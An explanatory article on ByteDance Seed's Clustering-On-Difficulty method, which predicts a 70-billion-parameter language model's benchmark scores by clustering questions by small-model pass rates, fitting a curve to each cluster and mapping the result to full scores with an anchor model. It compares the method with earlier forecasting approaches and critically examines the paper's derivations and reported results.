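# Clustering-On-Difficulty: ByteDance's method for predicting the benchmark scores of large language models

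## Forecasting a large model's benchmark scores from small ones

Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD) predicts a large language model's scores on standard tests before the model is trained. It was developed by ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group. Xu, Chen and colleagues described the method in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* in February 2025 and published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

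Training ByteDance's model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took 52,800 hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips. In proportion, the 70-billion-parameter model whose scores COD forecasts would need about four million hours. Developers want to know how well a model will perform before they commit that much processor time, so they train a series of much smaller models, test them, and extrapolate from the results.

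Xu and colleagues add a step before the extrapolation by sorting a test's questions into groups that small models improve on at a similar pace. They then extrapolate only the groups whose scores follow a regular trend and convert the result into a predicted score for the whole test. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the absolute gap between predicted and actual scores averaged 1.55 percentage points over eight tests.

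### Compute, loss and scores

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, which equals the operations per token times the number of tokens. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts, as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

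Loss falls with compute in a very regular way, close to a power law:

L(C) = αC^(−β) + γ

Here γ is the part of the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest by the same factor. If β were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the reducible part of the loss by about 11%. Developers can fit this curve to small models and predict a large model's loss with some confidence.

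Developers, though, usually care about the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For a single question, the measure is the pass rate, the share of repeated attempts that a model gets right. Scores behave less regularly than loss. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2×10²² FLOPs. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word keeps its meaning across two sentences, models stayed at chance until one trained with 2.5×10²⁴ FLOPs did better. A curve fitted below such a threshold is flat, so extrapolating it misses the jump. Wei and colleagues add that better data can lower the thresholds. Researchers also dispute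 how much the jumps result from the way tests are scored.

### Earlier forecasting methods

The most direct approach is to plot scores against compute, fit a curve and extend it. The difficulty is choosing the curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a flexible one, made of several power laws joined by smooth bends or "breaks". With one break it reads:

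y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity being scaled (compute, data or parameters), d is where the break occurs, f sets how sharp the break is, and c₁ is the change in slope there. Of the five formulas compared, this one extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks.

The formula is flexible because it has many unknown constants, six with one break and nine with two, but COD's experiment has only eight small models to fit them to. The formula also cannot be used to predict a sharp break beyond the fitted data. When Caballero and colleagues trained models on four-digit addition, the break came at about 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate correctly only with runs of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415, practically at the break.

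OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then turned to HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and split the others into six groups according to the performance of smaller models. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for the other five groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 scored lower than forecast on the easiest group.

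So the idea of grouping questions by how difficult they are for small models is older than COD. OpenAI did not provide a forecast for all of HumanEval or explain how it formed the groups. Xu and colleagues criticize the first omission but do not mention the groups.

A measured pass rate of zero may only mean that the model was given too few attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called PassUntil to address this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They let a model answer a question until it has succeeded r times, with r set to 1 or 2, and estimate the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. With a cap of 100,000 attempts, they could detect pass rates near 10⁻⁵, and they found that very small models improve steadily where ordinary scoring gives only zeros.

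Hu and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each question, using the model's loss on the correct answer to help where successes were too rare. They used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast a HumanEval pass rate of 5.987% for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The actual rate was 5.990%, and a single curve for the whole benchmark gave 6.55%. The question-by-question forecast is impressive, but it was the best of four results. On a task of guessing films from emoji, the same approach forecast 0.31% against an actual 0.26%. The target model was also not much larger than the models used in the fit. Because training data grew in proportion to model size, it took only about two and a half times the compute of the largest of them. PassUntil is also poorly suited to multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

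Another approach is to forecast a model's loss, which is predictable, and then convert it into a benchmark score. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers used the answer loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. They fitted one curve relating compute to this loss and another relating the loss to accuracy, and only slightly underestimated the accuracy of their largest model. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues used the general pre-training loss instead, and fitted the curve from loss to score only on models past the point of emergence. Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters with error margins of 5% and 10%, respectively.

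The weakness of forecasting in two steps is that the errors can add up. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast two models' scores to within about 2 points on four benchmarks, using 1% of the targets' compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, their forecasts were 10 to 11 points too low because the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy that goes with a given loss. They still found two steps better than one for the benchmarks they cared about most. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used 130 training runs at Apple and reached the opposite conclusion, which they attribute to compounding errors. Both routes work on some benchmarks and fail on others, so I think only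 the details remain open.

Xu and colleagues compared COD with four other methods: Chen and colleagues' loss-based method, a single exponential curve fitted directly to the score, a pass-rate forecast like those of OpenAI and PassUntil, and the broken power law. The average errors of these four methods on the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.10 to 5.29 points.

### The pilot study

Xu and colleagues argue against both traditions with a pilot study of three plots, two of which concern loss. On the CEval benchmark, smaller models scored higher than larger ones at the same training loss. Their explanation is that a small model needs more training steps to reach a given loss, and generalises better when it does. (The paper's reference for CEval leads to a benchmark of counterfactual text generation, which is probably a mistake for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.)

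The other loss plot compares learning-rate schedules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Some developers hold it constant, and others lower it gradually along a cosine curve. At equal loss, the models on the cosine schedule always scored worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that a low learning rate favours memorising over generalising, but the pilot study does not test this explanation.

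Other studies have found a closer link between loss and benchmark performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and concludes that loss indicates performance better than compute does. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that models with the same training data and similar loss perform very similarly on benchmarks, even when their training set-ups differ. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of all sizes and settings fall on one curve from validation loss to performance, but performance there is the average accuracy over five benchmarks, which can hide differences between runs on any one of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho give Xu and colleagues some support in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). In existing data, they found a close fit to a linear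 law between loss and performance in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes of set-up could alter the trend completely.

The pilot study, which tested each claim on one benchmark, shows that models with equal loss can have different scores, but not how often the difference is large enough to ruin a forecast. The point about learning-rate schedules matters little for COD's main experiment, where every model had a constant learning rate after a short warm-up.

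COD is based on the pattern in the third plot, which shows three clusters (groups of questions with similar difficulty) picked at random from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Their scores rise at different levels of compute and at different speeds, so no single simple curve describes them all. Some difference is expected because Xu and colleagues formed the clusters from the small models' pass rates. But the spread is real, so a curve for the whole benchmark combines groups of questions that improve in different ways.

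Krajewski and colleagues fitted one two-constant curve to each of twelve whole benchmarks. Their predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, though the target models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the models in the fit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) shares COD's view that no simple family of curves fits every task, but trains a neural network to extend accuracy curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves. Xu and colleagues overstate their novelty when they write that existing methods assume one scaling pattern for all questions, because OpenAI had already split questions into six groups and PassUntil had used separate curves.

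### The models and the benchmarks

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained nine models from scratch, eight small ones for the forecast and one target model. All nine have the same architecture, modelled on Meta's Llama 3.1, and were trained on the same mixture of multilingual text, with extra weight on science, code and general knowledge. Larger models were trained on more text, with the number of training tokens kept at about 17 times the number of operations per token. Training compute is the product of these two numbers.

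| Model | Operations per token (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122M | 1.535 | 26 | 4.0×10¹⁹ |
| 238M | 2.684 | 45 | 1.2×10²⁰ |
| 411M | 4.275 | 72 | 3.1×10²⁰ |
| 652M | 6.378 | 108 | 6.9×10²⁰ |
| 973M | 9.060 | 153 | 1.4×10²¹ |
| 1.9B | 16.436 | 277 | 4.6×10²¹ |
| 7B | 54.761 | 923 | 5.1×10²² |
| 12B | 91.609 | 1,544 | 1.4×10²³ |
| 70B (target) | 475.131 | 8,012 | 3.8×10²⁴ |

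The eight benchmarks contain about 61,000 questions in total. Each prompt includes a few solved examples. The models had no instruction tuning, because even a little can shift the scores.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 1,319 | 8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 | 4 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks of many kinds | 6,511 | 3 |
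| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 17,944 | 5 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 500 | 3 |
| AGIEval | Questions from exams for humans | 8,063 | 5 |
| DROP | Reading passages that call for counting or arithmetic | 9,536 | 3 |
| MMLU-pro | Difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 5 |

The eight small models together used about 5.2% of the target's compute, and the 12-billion-parameter model accounts for 71% of that. Compute jumps elevenfold between the 1.9-billion and 7-billion models, so the part of each curve nearest the target depends on just two models.

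COD's target model took 27 times as much training compute as its largest small model. That gap is much wider than PassUntil's, but well short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast or the roughly two-hundredfold gap that Bhagia and colleagues crossed to their 13-billion-parameter model. It is still wide enough for a new ability to appear within it. Models first scored above chance on Word in Context at 2.5×10²⁴ FLOPs, which is between the compute of COD's largest small model and that of its target.

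## Grouping questions by difficulty and fitting a curve to each group

COD groups a benchmark's questions using how often each small model answers each one correctly. Xu and colleagues had all eight small models attempt every question 100 times. The models picked each token at random according to its probability (temperature 1.0), but only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability (top-p 0.7), so repeated attempts could produce different answers.

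Xu and colleagues ran the same test on the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) just before and just after the chosen one, and averaged the three pass rates. If the true pass rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 attempts and about 3 with 300. Averaging also reduces the influence of the text a model saw just before a checkpoint was saved. For a benchmark of a million tokens, they estimate that 100 attempts by the 12-billion-parameter model take about 0.002% as much compute as training it.

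A question's difficulty vector lists its pass rates from the smallest model to the largest. For example, two hypothetical questions might have the vectors (0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.12, 0.45, 0.60) and (0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60). As models get larger, the pass rate is still rising quickly on the first question but has almost stopped rising on the second. The 12-billion-parameter model, the largest of the small models, gets both right 60% of the time, so a forecaster who looked only at its results could not tell the questions apart.

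*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a coarser scheme that ranks questions by a single difficulty level and cuts the ranking into equal groups. On six datasets, the trends for easy and hard questions at first roughly cancelled out as models grew, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once models improved on both. This result supports sorting questions before fitting a curve, but it also suggests a limitation of COD, whose curves can only rise and so cannot fit a group whose scores fall as models grow.

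The published appendix gives the difficulty vectors nine dimensions, although there were only eight small models and the target model would be the ninth. Xu and colleagues state that they did not use the target's results, so the number is probably an error. If the vectors did include those results, the clusters contain information about the scores they were meant to predict.

### How the clustering works

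Before clustering, COD sets aside questions that every small model fails on every attempt, because these results don't show when larger models will start to succeed. Mixing these questions with ones that models solve occasionally would also lower the cluster's average and distort its curve. However, even with 300 attempts, a question with a true pass rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of showing only failures, and the top-p limit rules out some unlikely but correct answers.

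COD groups the remaining vectors with a modified form of MeanShift, an older clustering algorithm. MeanShift draws a sphere around each point, moves the sphere to the average of the points inside it, and repeats the move until the sphere stops. Points whose spheres stop at the same place form a cluster. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance, which is useful because the right number differs between benchmarks.

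Plain MeanShift can leave a question far from the centre of its cluster, so COD adds a limit on distance and a minimum size:

1. Run MeanShift on all questions that do not yet belong to a cluster.
2. Release every question that lies farther from its cluster's centre than the radius, which is at most 0.3.
3. Dissolve any cluster with fewer than 10 questions, because the average of a very small cluster is unstable.
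4. Repeat with the released questions until nothing changes. The questions still without a cluster are outliers.

A distance of 0.3 means a gap of 30 percentage points on one model, or about 11 points on each of the eight models. This measure ignores the order of the models. Xu and colleagues give the example of a cluster centred on (0, 0, 0, 0.5). The vectors (0, 0, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0, 0, 0.5) are equally far from it, but the first fits a question that gets easier as models grow, while the second looks like noise. They suggest smoothing the vectors to account for the order, but did not do so in their experiment.

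The small models must also be large enough to show differences in difficulty. If the target model has around 10 billion parameters, the small models might have at most 2 billion, and many vectors would be close to zero. Xu and colleagues concede that question-by-question methods such as PassUntil tend to be more robust in that case.

### Comparing the clustering methods

Xu and colleagues compared their algorithm with plain MeanShift and two other standard methods, K-Means and DBSCAN. K-Means assigns every question to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The team also built a stricter version of K-Means that limits each cluster's radius and searches for the number of clusters. DBSCAN joins neighbouring points in dense regions, so a long chain of neighbours can put very different questions in one cluster.

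The table below comes from an earlier version of the paper and averages results over all eight benchmarks. That version used a slightly different method to convert the subset's score into a score for the full benchmark, so COD's average error is 1.63 points here and 1.55 in the published version.

| Method | Average distance within clusters | Outliers | Average final error (points) | Largest final error (points) |
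|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Means | 0.40 | none | 3.06 | 8.99 |
| DBSCAN | 0.57 | 6.8% | 3.44 | 6.27 |
| MeanShift | 0.26 | 7.5% | 2.51 | 4.90 |
| K-Means with radius limit | 0.15 | 13.2% | 2.82 | 5.56 |
| MeanShift with radius limit (COD) | 0.19 | 13.8% | 1.63 | 2.38 |

For DBSCAN, the published paper gives an average final error of 6.43 and a largest error of 4.36. These can't both be right, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. Calculated from the individual results, the average is 3.44 and the largest error is 6.27.

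COD's clustering algorithm did best on both measures of error. The stricter K-Means made the tightest clusters but forecast less accurately than plain MeanShift, so tight clusters do not fully explain the ranking. Xu and colleagues attribute the stricter K-Means's lower accuracy to its unstable search for the number of clusters. The ranking also depends on the actual scores of a single target model, so some of the differences may be luck, and a developer could not have used the ranking to choose a method before those scores were known. Plain K-Means forecast the GSM8K score almost perfectly but missed the BBH score by 9 points.

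### The curve for each cluster

Within each cluster, COD averages the questions' pass rates for each small model. This gives eight scores, to which it fits the curve

y(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where y is the expected score and a, b, c and g are constants to be fitted. Xu and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions:

- **Power law:** the average answer loss over the questions falls with compute as aC^(−b) + c.
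- **Direct answers:** each question has one correct answer, and the model gives it without writing out any reasoning. The pass rate is then the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens.
- **Guessing:** if the set of possible answers is limited, a model that cannot solve a question guesses and is right with probability g.

Because the negative logarithm of a product is the sum of the negative logarithms, a question's answer loss under the direct-answer assumption is −log(pass rate), and its pass rate is exp(−loss). If all questions in the cluster have the same loss, substituting the power law for that loss gives p = exp(−aC^(−b) − c). The model solves a share p of the questions and guesses correctly on a share g of the rest, so the total share it answers correctly is p + (1 − p)g, or g + (1 − g)p.

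As an invented example for questions with four options each, suppose C is measured in units of 10²¹ FLOPs and the fit gives g = 0.25, a = 1.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.05.

| Model | C (10²¹ FLOPs) | Answer loss, aC^(−b) + c | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122M | 0.04 | 5.49 | 25.3% |
| 973M | 1.39 | 1.36 | 44.2% |
| 12B | 141 | 0.26 | 83.0% |
| 70B (target) | 3,807 | 0.11 | 92.5% |
| Unlimited compute | ∞ | 0.05 | 96.3% |

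The smallest model does barely better than chance. The score climbs steeply as models get larger, then flattens out below 100% because of the irreducible loss c, which can come from ambiguous questions or gaps in the training data.

Compute can be the only input because all the models have the same ratio of training tokens to operations per token. Krajewski and colleagues rely on a similar condition, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, for their simpler law with two constants. For each cluster, COD fits a curve with four constants to only eight scores.

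Hu and colleagues had already plotted log(−log(pass rate)) against the logarithm of model size and found an almost straight line. This means that the pass rate is approximately exp(−aN^(−b)), where N is the number of parameters. COD's curve has the same form, but it uses compute instead of model size and adds constants for guessing and for the ceiling.

The derivation has two problems. First, the top-p limit breaks the link between pass rate and loss, because a model that gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.75 will produce it every time. Second, the derivation counts guesses twice. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 already passes 25% of the time, but the formula adds a further allowance for guessing and gives about 44%. The formula works only if exp(−loss) is the probability that the model answers correctly without guessing. COD fits all four constants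 to measured scores, so neither problem necessarily makes its forecasts inaccurate, but the constants may not have exactly the meanings the theory gives them.

### Why a cluster's questions should be similar

The step from a single question to a whole cluster is exact only if the questions also have equal losses. The power law describes the average loss, so it leads to exp(−average loss). A benchmark score is the average of exp(−loss) over the questions, which is higher than exp(−average loss) whenever the losses differ.

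Two questions with losses of 0.5 and 1.5 have pass rates of 0.607 and 0.223, which average 0.415. Their average loss is 1, so the curve would predict exp(−1), or 0.368, which is 4.7 percentage points too low. With losses of 0.9 and 1.1, the gap is about 0.2 percentage points. The gap shrinks roughly with the square of the spread in losses, which is the mathematical reason to group questions of similar difficulty.

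Xu and colleagues include a correction for this gap in their theorem, but they define it incorrectly. They first prove a lemma that the arithmetic mean of a set of positive numbers exceeds their geometric mean (the exponential of their average logarithm) by approximately σ²/(2μ), where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² the variance. Here the numbers are pass rates, and for the two questions above the formula gives 0.044, close to the true gap of 0.047. But the theorem defines μ and σ² as the mean and variance of the *losses*, which gives 0.125, more than two and a half times the true gap. To use losses, the correction would have to be ½σ²·exp(−μ), which gives 0.046.

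The mistake does not affect the forecasts, because COD leaves the correction out of the curve it fits. The argument for clustering also holds, since the gap still disappears as the losses in a cluster become equal.

### Answers with written-out reasoning

The direct-answer assumption fails when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as models often do on mathematics problems. Many different solutions can lead to the same correct result, and the pass rate is the sum of their probabilities. If a model could write any of ten correct solutions, each with a probability of 5%, its pass rate would be 50%. But the loss on one reference solution would be about 3.0, so the estimated pass rate would be exp(−3.0), or about 5%.

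The same is true of programming problems such as those in MBPP, because many different programs can pass the same tests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover written-out reasoning, though they report reasonable forecasts there. For such benchmarks the curve is an empirical fit. Its shape is plausible, with a floor, a steep middle and a ceiling, but the theorem does not justify this exact formula.

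The researchers left out multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options instead of asking it to write an answer. The theory fails on these tests in a different way, because a model can score a point by giving the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, even if it would hardly ever write that answer itself.

### Choosing the clusters to extrapolate

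The small models already score near the maximum on some clusters and barely above the minimum on others, so those scores provide little information for fitting a curve. COD keeps a cluster only if its score rises with model size and its curve approaches a high enough maximum. In practice, the fitted constants must satisfy a > 1, b > 0.1 and 0 ≤ c < 1, limits that Xu and colleagues set in advance.

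The condition on b requires each tenfold increase in compute to remove at least 21% of the reducible loss. The condition on c is lenient enough that COD can keep a cluster on which even a model with unlimited compute would fail most of the questions. At c = 1, the curve levels off at 37% accuracy if guesses are never right, and at 53% if one in four is.

The threshold on a can be reused only with the same unit of compute, because a is the reducible loss when C equals one unit. With units of 10²¹ FLOPs, requiring a > 1 excludes clusters that models of roughly a billion parameters already solve fairly often. The curve in the example above has an a of 1.5 in these units but about 380 million in single FLOPs, where the condition would exclude almost nothing.

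Xu and colleagues also varied the thresholds and report that the forecasts were relatively insensitive to them. They describe one test, with c < 0.5, as relaxing the limit, but it tightens the limit by raising the lowest permitted ceiling, without guessing, from 37% to 61%. The test supports using a stricter limit on c but does not show whether a looser one would work.

The questions in the surviving clusters form the predictable subset, which contains 94% of MMLU-Pro, 77% of MATH and 53% of BBH. Many of the missing MATH questions are so hard that even the 12-billion-parameter model scores near zero on them. The missing BBH questions come from all levels of difficulty, and scores on some of them fluctuate with little overall improvement as compute grows. Xu and colleagues suggest judging a benchmark's quality by the size of its predictable subset, because small models' results are more reliable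 evidence about large models when the subset is large. This would measure how convenient the benchmark is for forecasters, since a benchmark full of questions that small models cannot solve may still be a very good test of large models.

COD forecasts the target model's score on the predictable subset by extending each cluster's curve to that model's compute and averaging the results, weighting each cluster by its number of questions.

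### Testing the formula

Xu and colleagues removed g, c or both from the curve to check whether it needs all its constants. The table gives the errors from the earlier version of the paper, in percentage points, on the predictable subset.

| Formula | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Without c | 2.14 | 1.40 | 3.85 |
| Without g | 10.27 | 4.04 | 4.40 |
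| Without g and c | 8.90 | 3.81 | 4.30 |

The constant g matters most, especially on BBH, where many questions have only a few possible answers and small models score points by guessing. Without g, the curve must start at zero and cannot fit those scores. Removing c forces the curve to approach 100%. This matters much less on MATH than on MMLU-Pro, where such a curve fits the target model's score poorly.

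Removing g also more than triples the error on MATH, whose answers are mostly numbers or expressions that are hard to guess. There, g probably helps mainly because an extra constant lets the curve fit the data more closely, rather than because it accounts for guessing.

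## From the predictable questions to the full score, and how accurate the forecasts were

The cluster curves give a forecast for the predictable subset only. If the subset had one cluster of 200 questions with a forecast of 90% and another of 100 questions with a forecast of 60%, the subset's forecast would be 80%. But developers compare models on whole benchmarks, so COD still has to account for the questions it set aside.

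How much those questions matter depends on the benchmark. If w is the predictable subset's share of the questions, then

full score = w × (score on the subset) + (1 − w) × (score on the excluded questions)

On BBH, w is 0.53. Suppose a model gets 85% on the subset. Its full score is 80.3% if it gets 75% on the excluded questions, and 75.6% if it gets 65%. On MMLU-Pro, where w is 0.94, the same ten-point difference would change the full score by only 0.6 points.

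### The mapping

COD fits a curve, called the mapping, that converts a score on the subset into a score on the full benchmark, so it does not forecast the excluded questions separately. Each small model provides one point for fitting the curve, because the researchers know both of its scores. They also require the curve to be smooth, to rise throughout, and to pass through (0,0) and (1,1). COD therefore predicts a full-benchmark score of zero for a model that fails every question in the subset and a perfect score for one that answers them all correctly.

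Xu and colleagues justify the mapping by noting that the excluded questions are usually of the same types as the others, so a model that does better on the subset should also do better overall. This is plausible, but it shows only that the curve rises. Forecasting a score also requires the curve's exact shape, and for that COD relies on the assumption that different models with the same subset score do about equally well on the excluded questions.

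The point (1,1) is also questionable on MATH, where many of the roughly 1,150 excluded questions are very hard. A model could answer every predictable question and still fail hundreds of these.

In the preprint, the mapping was a quartic polynomial. With both endpoints fixed, it can be written as

f(x) = k₁x + k₂x² + k₃x³ + (1 − k₁ − k₂ − k₃)x⁴

where x is the subset score and the three constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ come from the fit. The preprint compares the final errors, in percentage points, for four types of curve:

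| Mapping curve | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 3.38 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Quartic polynomial | 1.77 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Quintic polynomial | 0.18 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| Cubic spline | 0.68 | 1.31 | 1.37 |

A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves joined smoothly. Xu and colleagues at first rejected it because they thought it followed the points too closely. They preferred the quartic to the quintic because the quartic has fewer constants. In the published version, they switched to a cubic spline.

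The choice of curve makes little difference to the error on MMLU-Pro and MATH. On BBH, where the mapping has to account for almost half of the questions, the error ranges from 0.18 to 3.38 points depending on the curve, so the paper's description of the results as fairly robust to this choice does not hold there.

### The anchor model

The small models mostly score lower than the target model will, so the target's score probably falls between the best small model's point and (1,1), where no other points constrain the curve. COD adds a point in this gap using an anchor model, an existing large model whose scores are known. In the published version, the anchor is Qwen2-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

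The researchers test the anchor on the benchmark, record its scores on the subset and on the full set, and add the pair as another point for the mapping. They don't need to know how much compute Alibaba used, as long as the relationship between the two scores is about the same for Qwen2-72B as for their own model. If COD forecasts that the target will match Qwen2-72B's score on the subset, its forecast for the full benchmark will be close to Qwen2-72B's full score. If it forecasts a higher subset score, it takes the full score from a point further up the curve.

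Some evidence suggests that the relationship carries over between models. For the preprint, Xu and colleagues tried two anchors with different training data and architectures. One was Qwen2-72B, and the other was an in-house model trained on the same data as the target. The in-house model used a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks ("experts"). The two anchors worked about equally well. COD's mean error was 1.59 points with Qwen2-72B and 1.63 with the in-house model. Without an anchor, the mean error was 3.96 points and the largest was 8.80, on MBPP.

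### Results for the 70-billion-parameter model

In the published version, COD's mean error is 1.55 points, half that of the best of the four competing methods, and its largest error is 2.68 points. The table shows the errors of COD, the exponential curve and the broken power law, the last two being the competitors that Xu and colleagues also tested with the anchor.

| Benchmark | COD | COD, no anchor | Exponential | Exponential with anchor | Broken power law | Broken power law with anchor |
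|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.68 | 3.10 | 4.00 | 0.56 | 4.23 | 0.18 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 3.99 | 3.86 | 5.75 | 5.88 | 5.77 |
| BBH | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 13.05 | 1.28 |
| TriviaQA | 1.97 | 2.38 | 0.68 | 2.25 | 5.86 | 4.17 |
| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 2.82 | 2.55 | 4.22 |
| AGIEval | 1.64 | 4.98 | 6.00 | 6.42 | 0.82 | 6.65 |
| DROP | 1.05 | 2.86 | 4.11 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.39 | 1.32 | 3.72 | 4.80 | 7.42 | 5.10 |
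| Mean | 1.55 | 2.65 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 5.17 | 3.60 |
| Largest | 2.68 | 4.98 | 6.00 | 6.42 | 13.05 | 6.65 |

Xu and colleagues call a forecast accurate if its error is below 2 points and invalid if its error is above 5. By that standard, six of COD's eight forecasts are accurate and none is invalid. Their stated aim is to keep the worst error small, which matters more than the average error to a developer about to train one expensive model.

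The exponential curve was more accurate than COD on TriviaQA and MBPP, and the broken power law was more accurate on AGIEval. But a developer couldn't have known in advance which method would do well on which benchmark, and the broken power law's forecast for BBH was off by 13 points.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the anchor

COD's advantage is much smaller without the anchor. Its mean error rises from 1.55 to 2.65 points, against 3.10 for the exponential curve, which also uses no anchor. Sorting the questions into clusters, fitting a curve to each cluster and mapping the result to the full benchmark therefore lowered the mean error by less than half a point compared with fitting one curve to the scores. About two-thirds of that improvement comes from MMLU-Pro alone, and the exponential curve is more accurate on three of the eight benchmarks.

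The anchor made COD's forecasts more accurate on six benchmarks, but less accurate on MBPP and slightly less accurate on MMLU-Pro, although Xu and colleagues write that it consistently improves accuracy. Three-quarters of the total improvement came from MATH and AGIEval.

An even simpler forecast is that the target will get the same scores as Qwen2-72B. The paper does not include this comparison, but a calculation from its table of scores gives a mean error of 2.62 points and a largest error of 5.96. On average, copying the scores of another company's model would have been about as accurate as COD without the anchor, and more accurate than all four competing methods.

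Copying worked well here because Qwen2-72B happened to be about as capable as ByteDance's model. A developer would need the small models' results to judge whether to expect such a match. COD with the anchor was still about a point more accurate than copying, and this improvement is a fairer measure of what COD adds than its improvement over methods that had no information about any large model.

Xu and colleagues address part of this problem by adding the same anchor, Qwen2-72B, as an extra point when fitting the exponential curve and the broken power law. The mean errors were 3.08 and 3.60, still about twice COD's. They explain that models trained on different data improve differently with compute, so Qwen2-72B's score is a poor predictor of what ByteDance's models would score with the same compute. COD avoids this mismatch because it uses the anchor only to relate the subset to the full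 benchmark.

This argument is reasonable, but they go too far when they say the two competitors gained nothing from the anchor. The broken power law's mean error fell by 1.57 points, more than COD's did. Nearly all of that improvement came from BBH, where the anchor removed the 13-point miss. On GSM8K, both competitors became far more accurate than COD. The test also covers only one way of using the anchor. A developer could, for example, average the exponential curve's forecast with Qwen2-72B's score.

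The paper also reports a variant of COD without the mapping, with a mean error of 2.24 points, about 0.7 points more than full COD. This variant also uses a different clustering method, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the mapping. The variant did better than full COD without the anchor, which suggests that the mapping may be of little use until a large model helps to set its upper end.

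### Further training and a different architecture

Many developers finish training with a phase in which they lower the learning rate and use higher-quality data. Benchmark scores often rise sharply in this phase, so a forecast that ignores it is a poor guide to the finished model's scores. Xu and colleagues put all nine models through such a phase, with roughly an eighth as many tokens as in the main training. They kept the earlier clusters, fitted new curves to the small models' new scores, and forecast the target's scores again.

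| Benchmark | Actual (%) | Forecast (%) | Forecast minus actual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.68 | 56.35 | +3.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.34 | 62.11 | +2.77 |
| GSM8K | 91.81 | 93.10 | +1.29 |
| DROP | 81.39 | 82.34 | +0.95 |
| MBPP | 73.20 | 72.42 | −0.78 |
| AGIEval | 64.18 | 63.22 | −0.96 |
| BBH | 85.32 | 83.05 | −2.27 |
| TriviaQA | 84.05 | 79.29 | −4.76 |

The mean error was 2.18 points and the largest was 4.76. Half of the forecasts were too high and half too low, so there is no sign of a general bias. Xu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the larger misses. The first is that a little training on mathematical data can raise mathematics scores a lot, which makes the small models' results volatile. The second is that the new data may have contained little that helps with TriviaQA, so scores there could fluctuate without improving.

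The forecasts are still useful, since they were within 5 points of the actual score on every benchmark even though both the data and the learning rate had changed. But they are for a later stage of the same target model, so they provide less independent evidence than forecasts for a second large model would.

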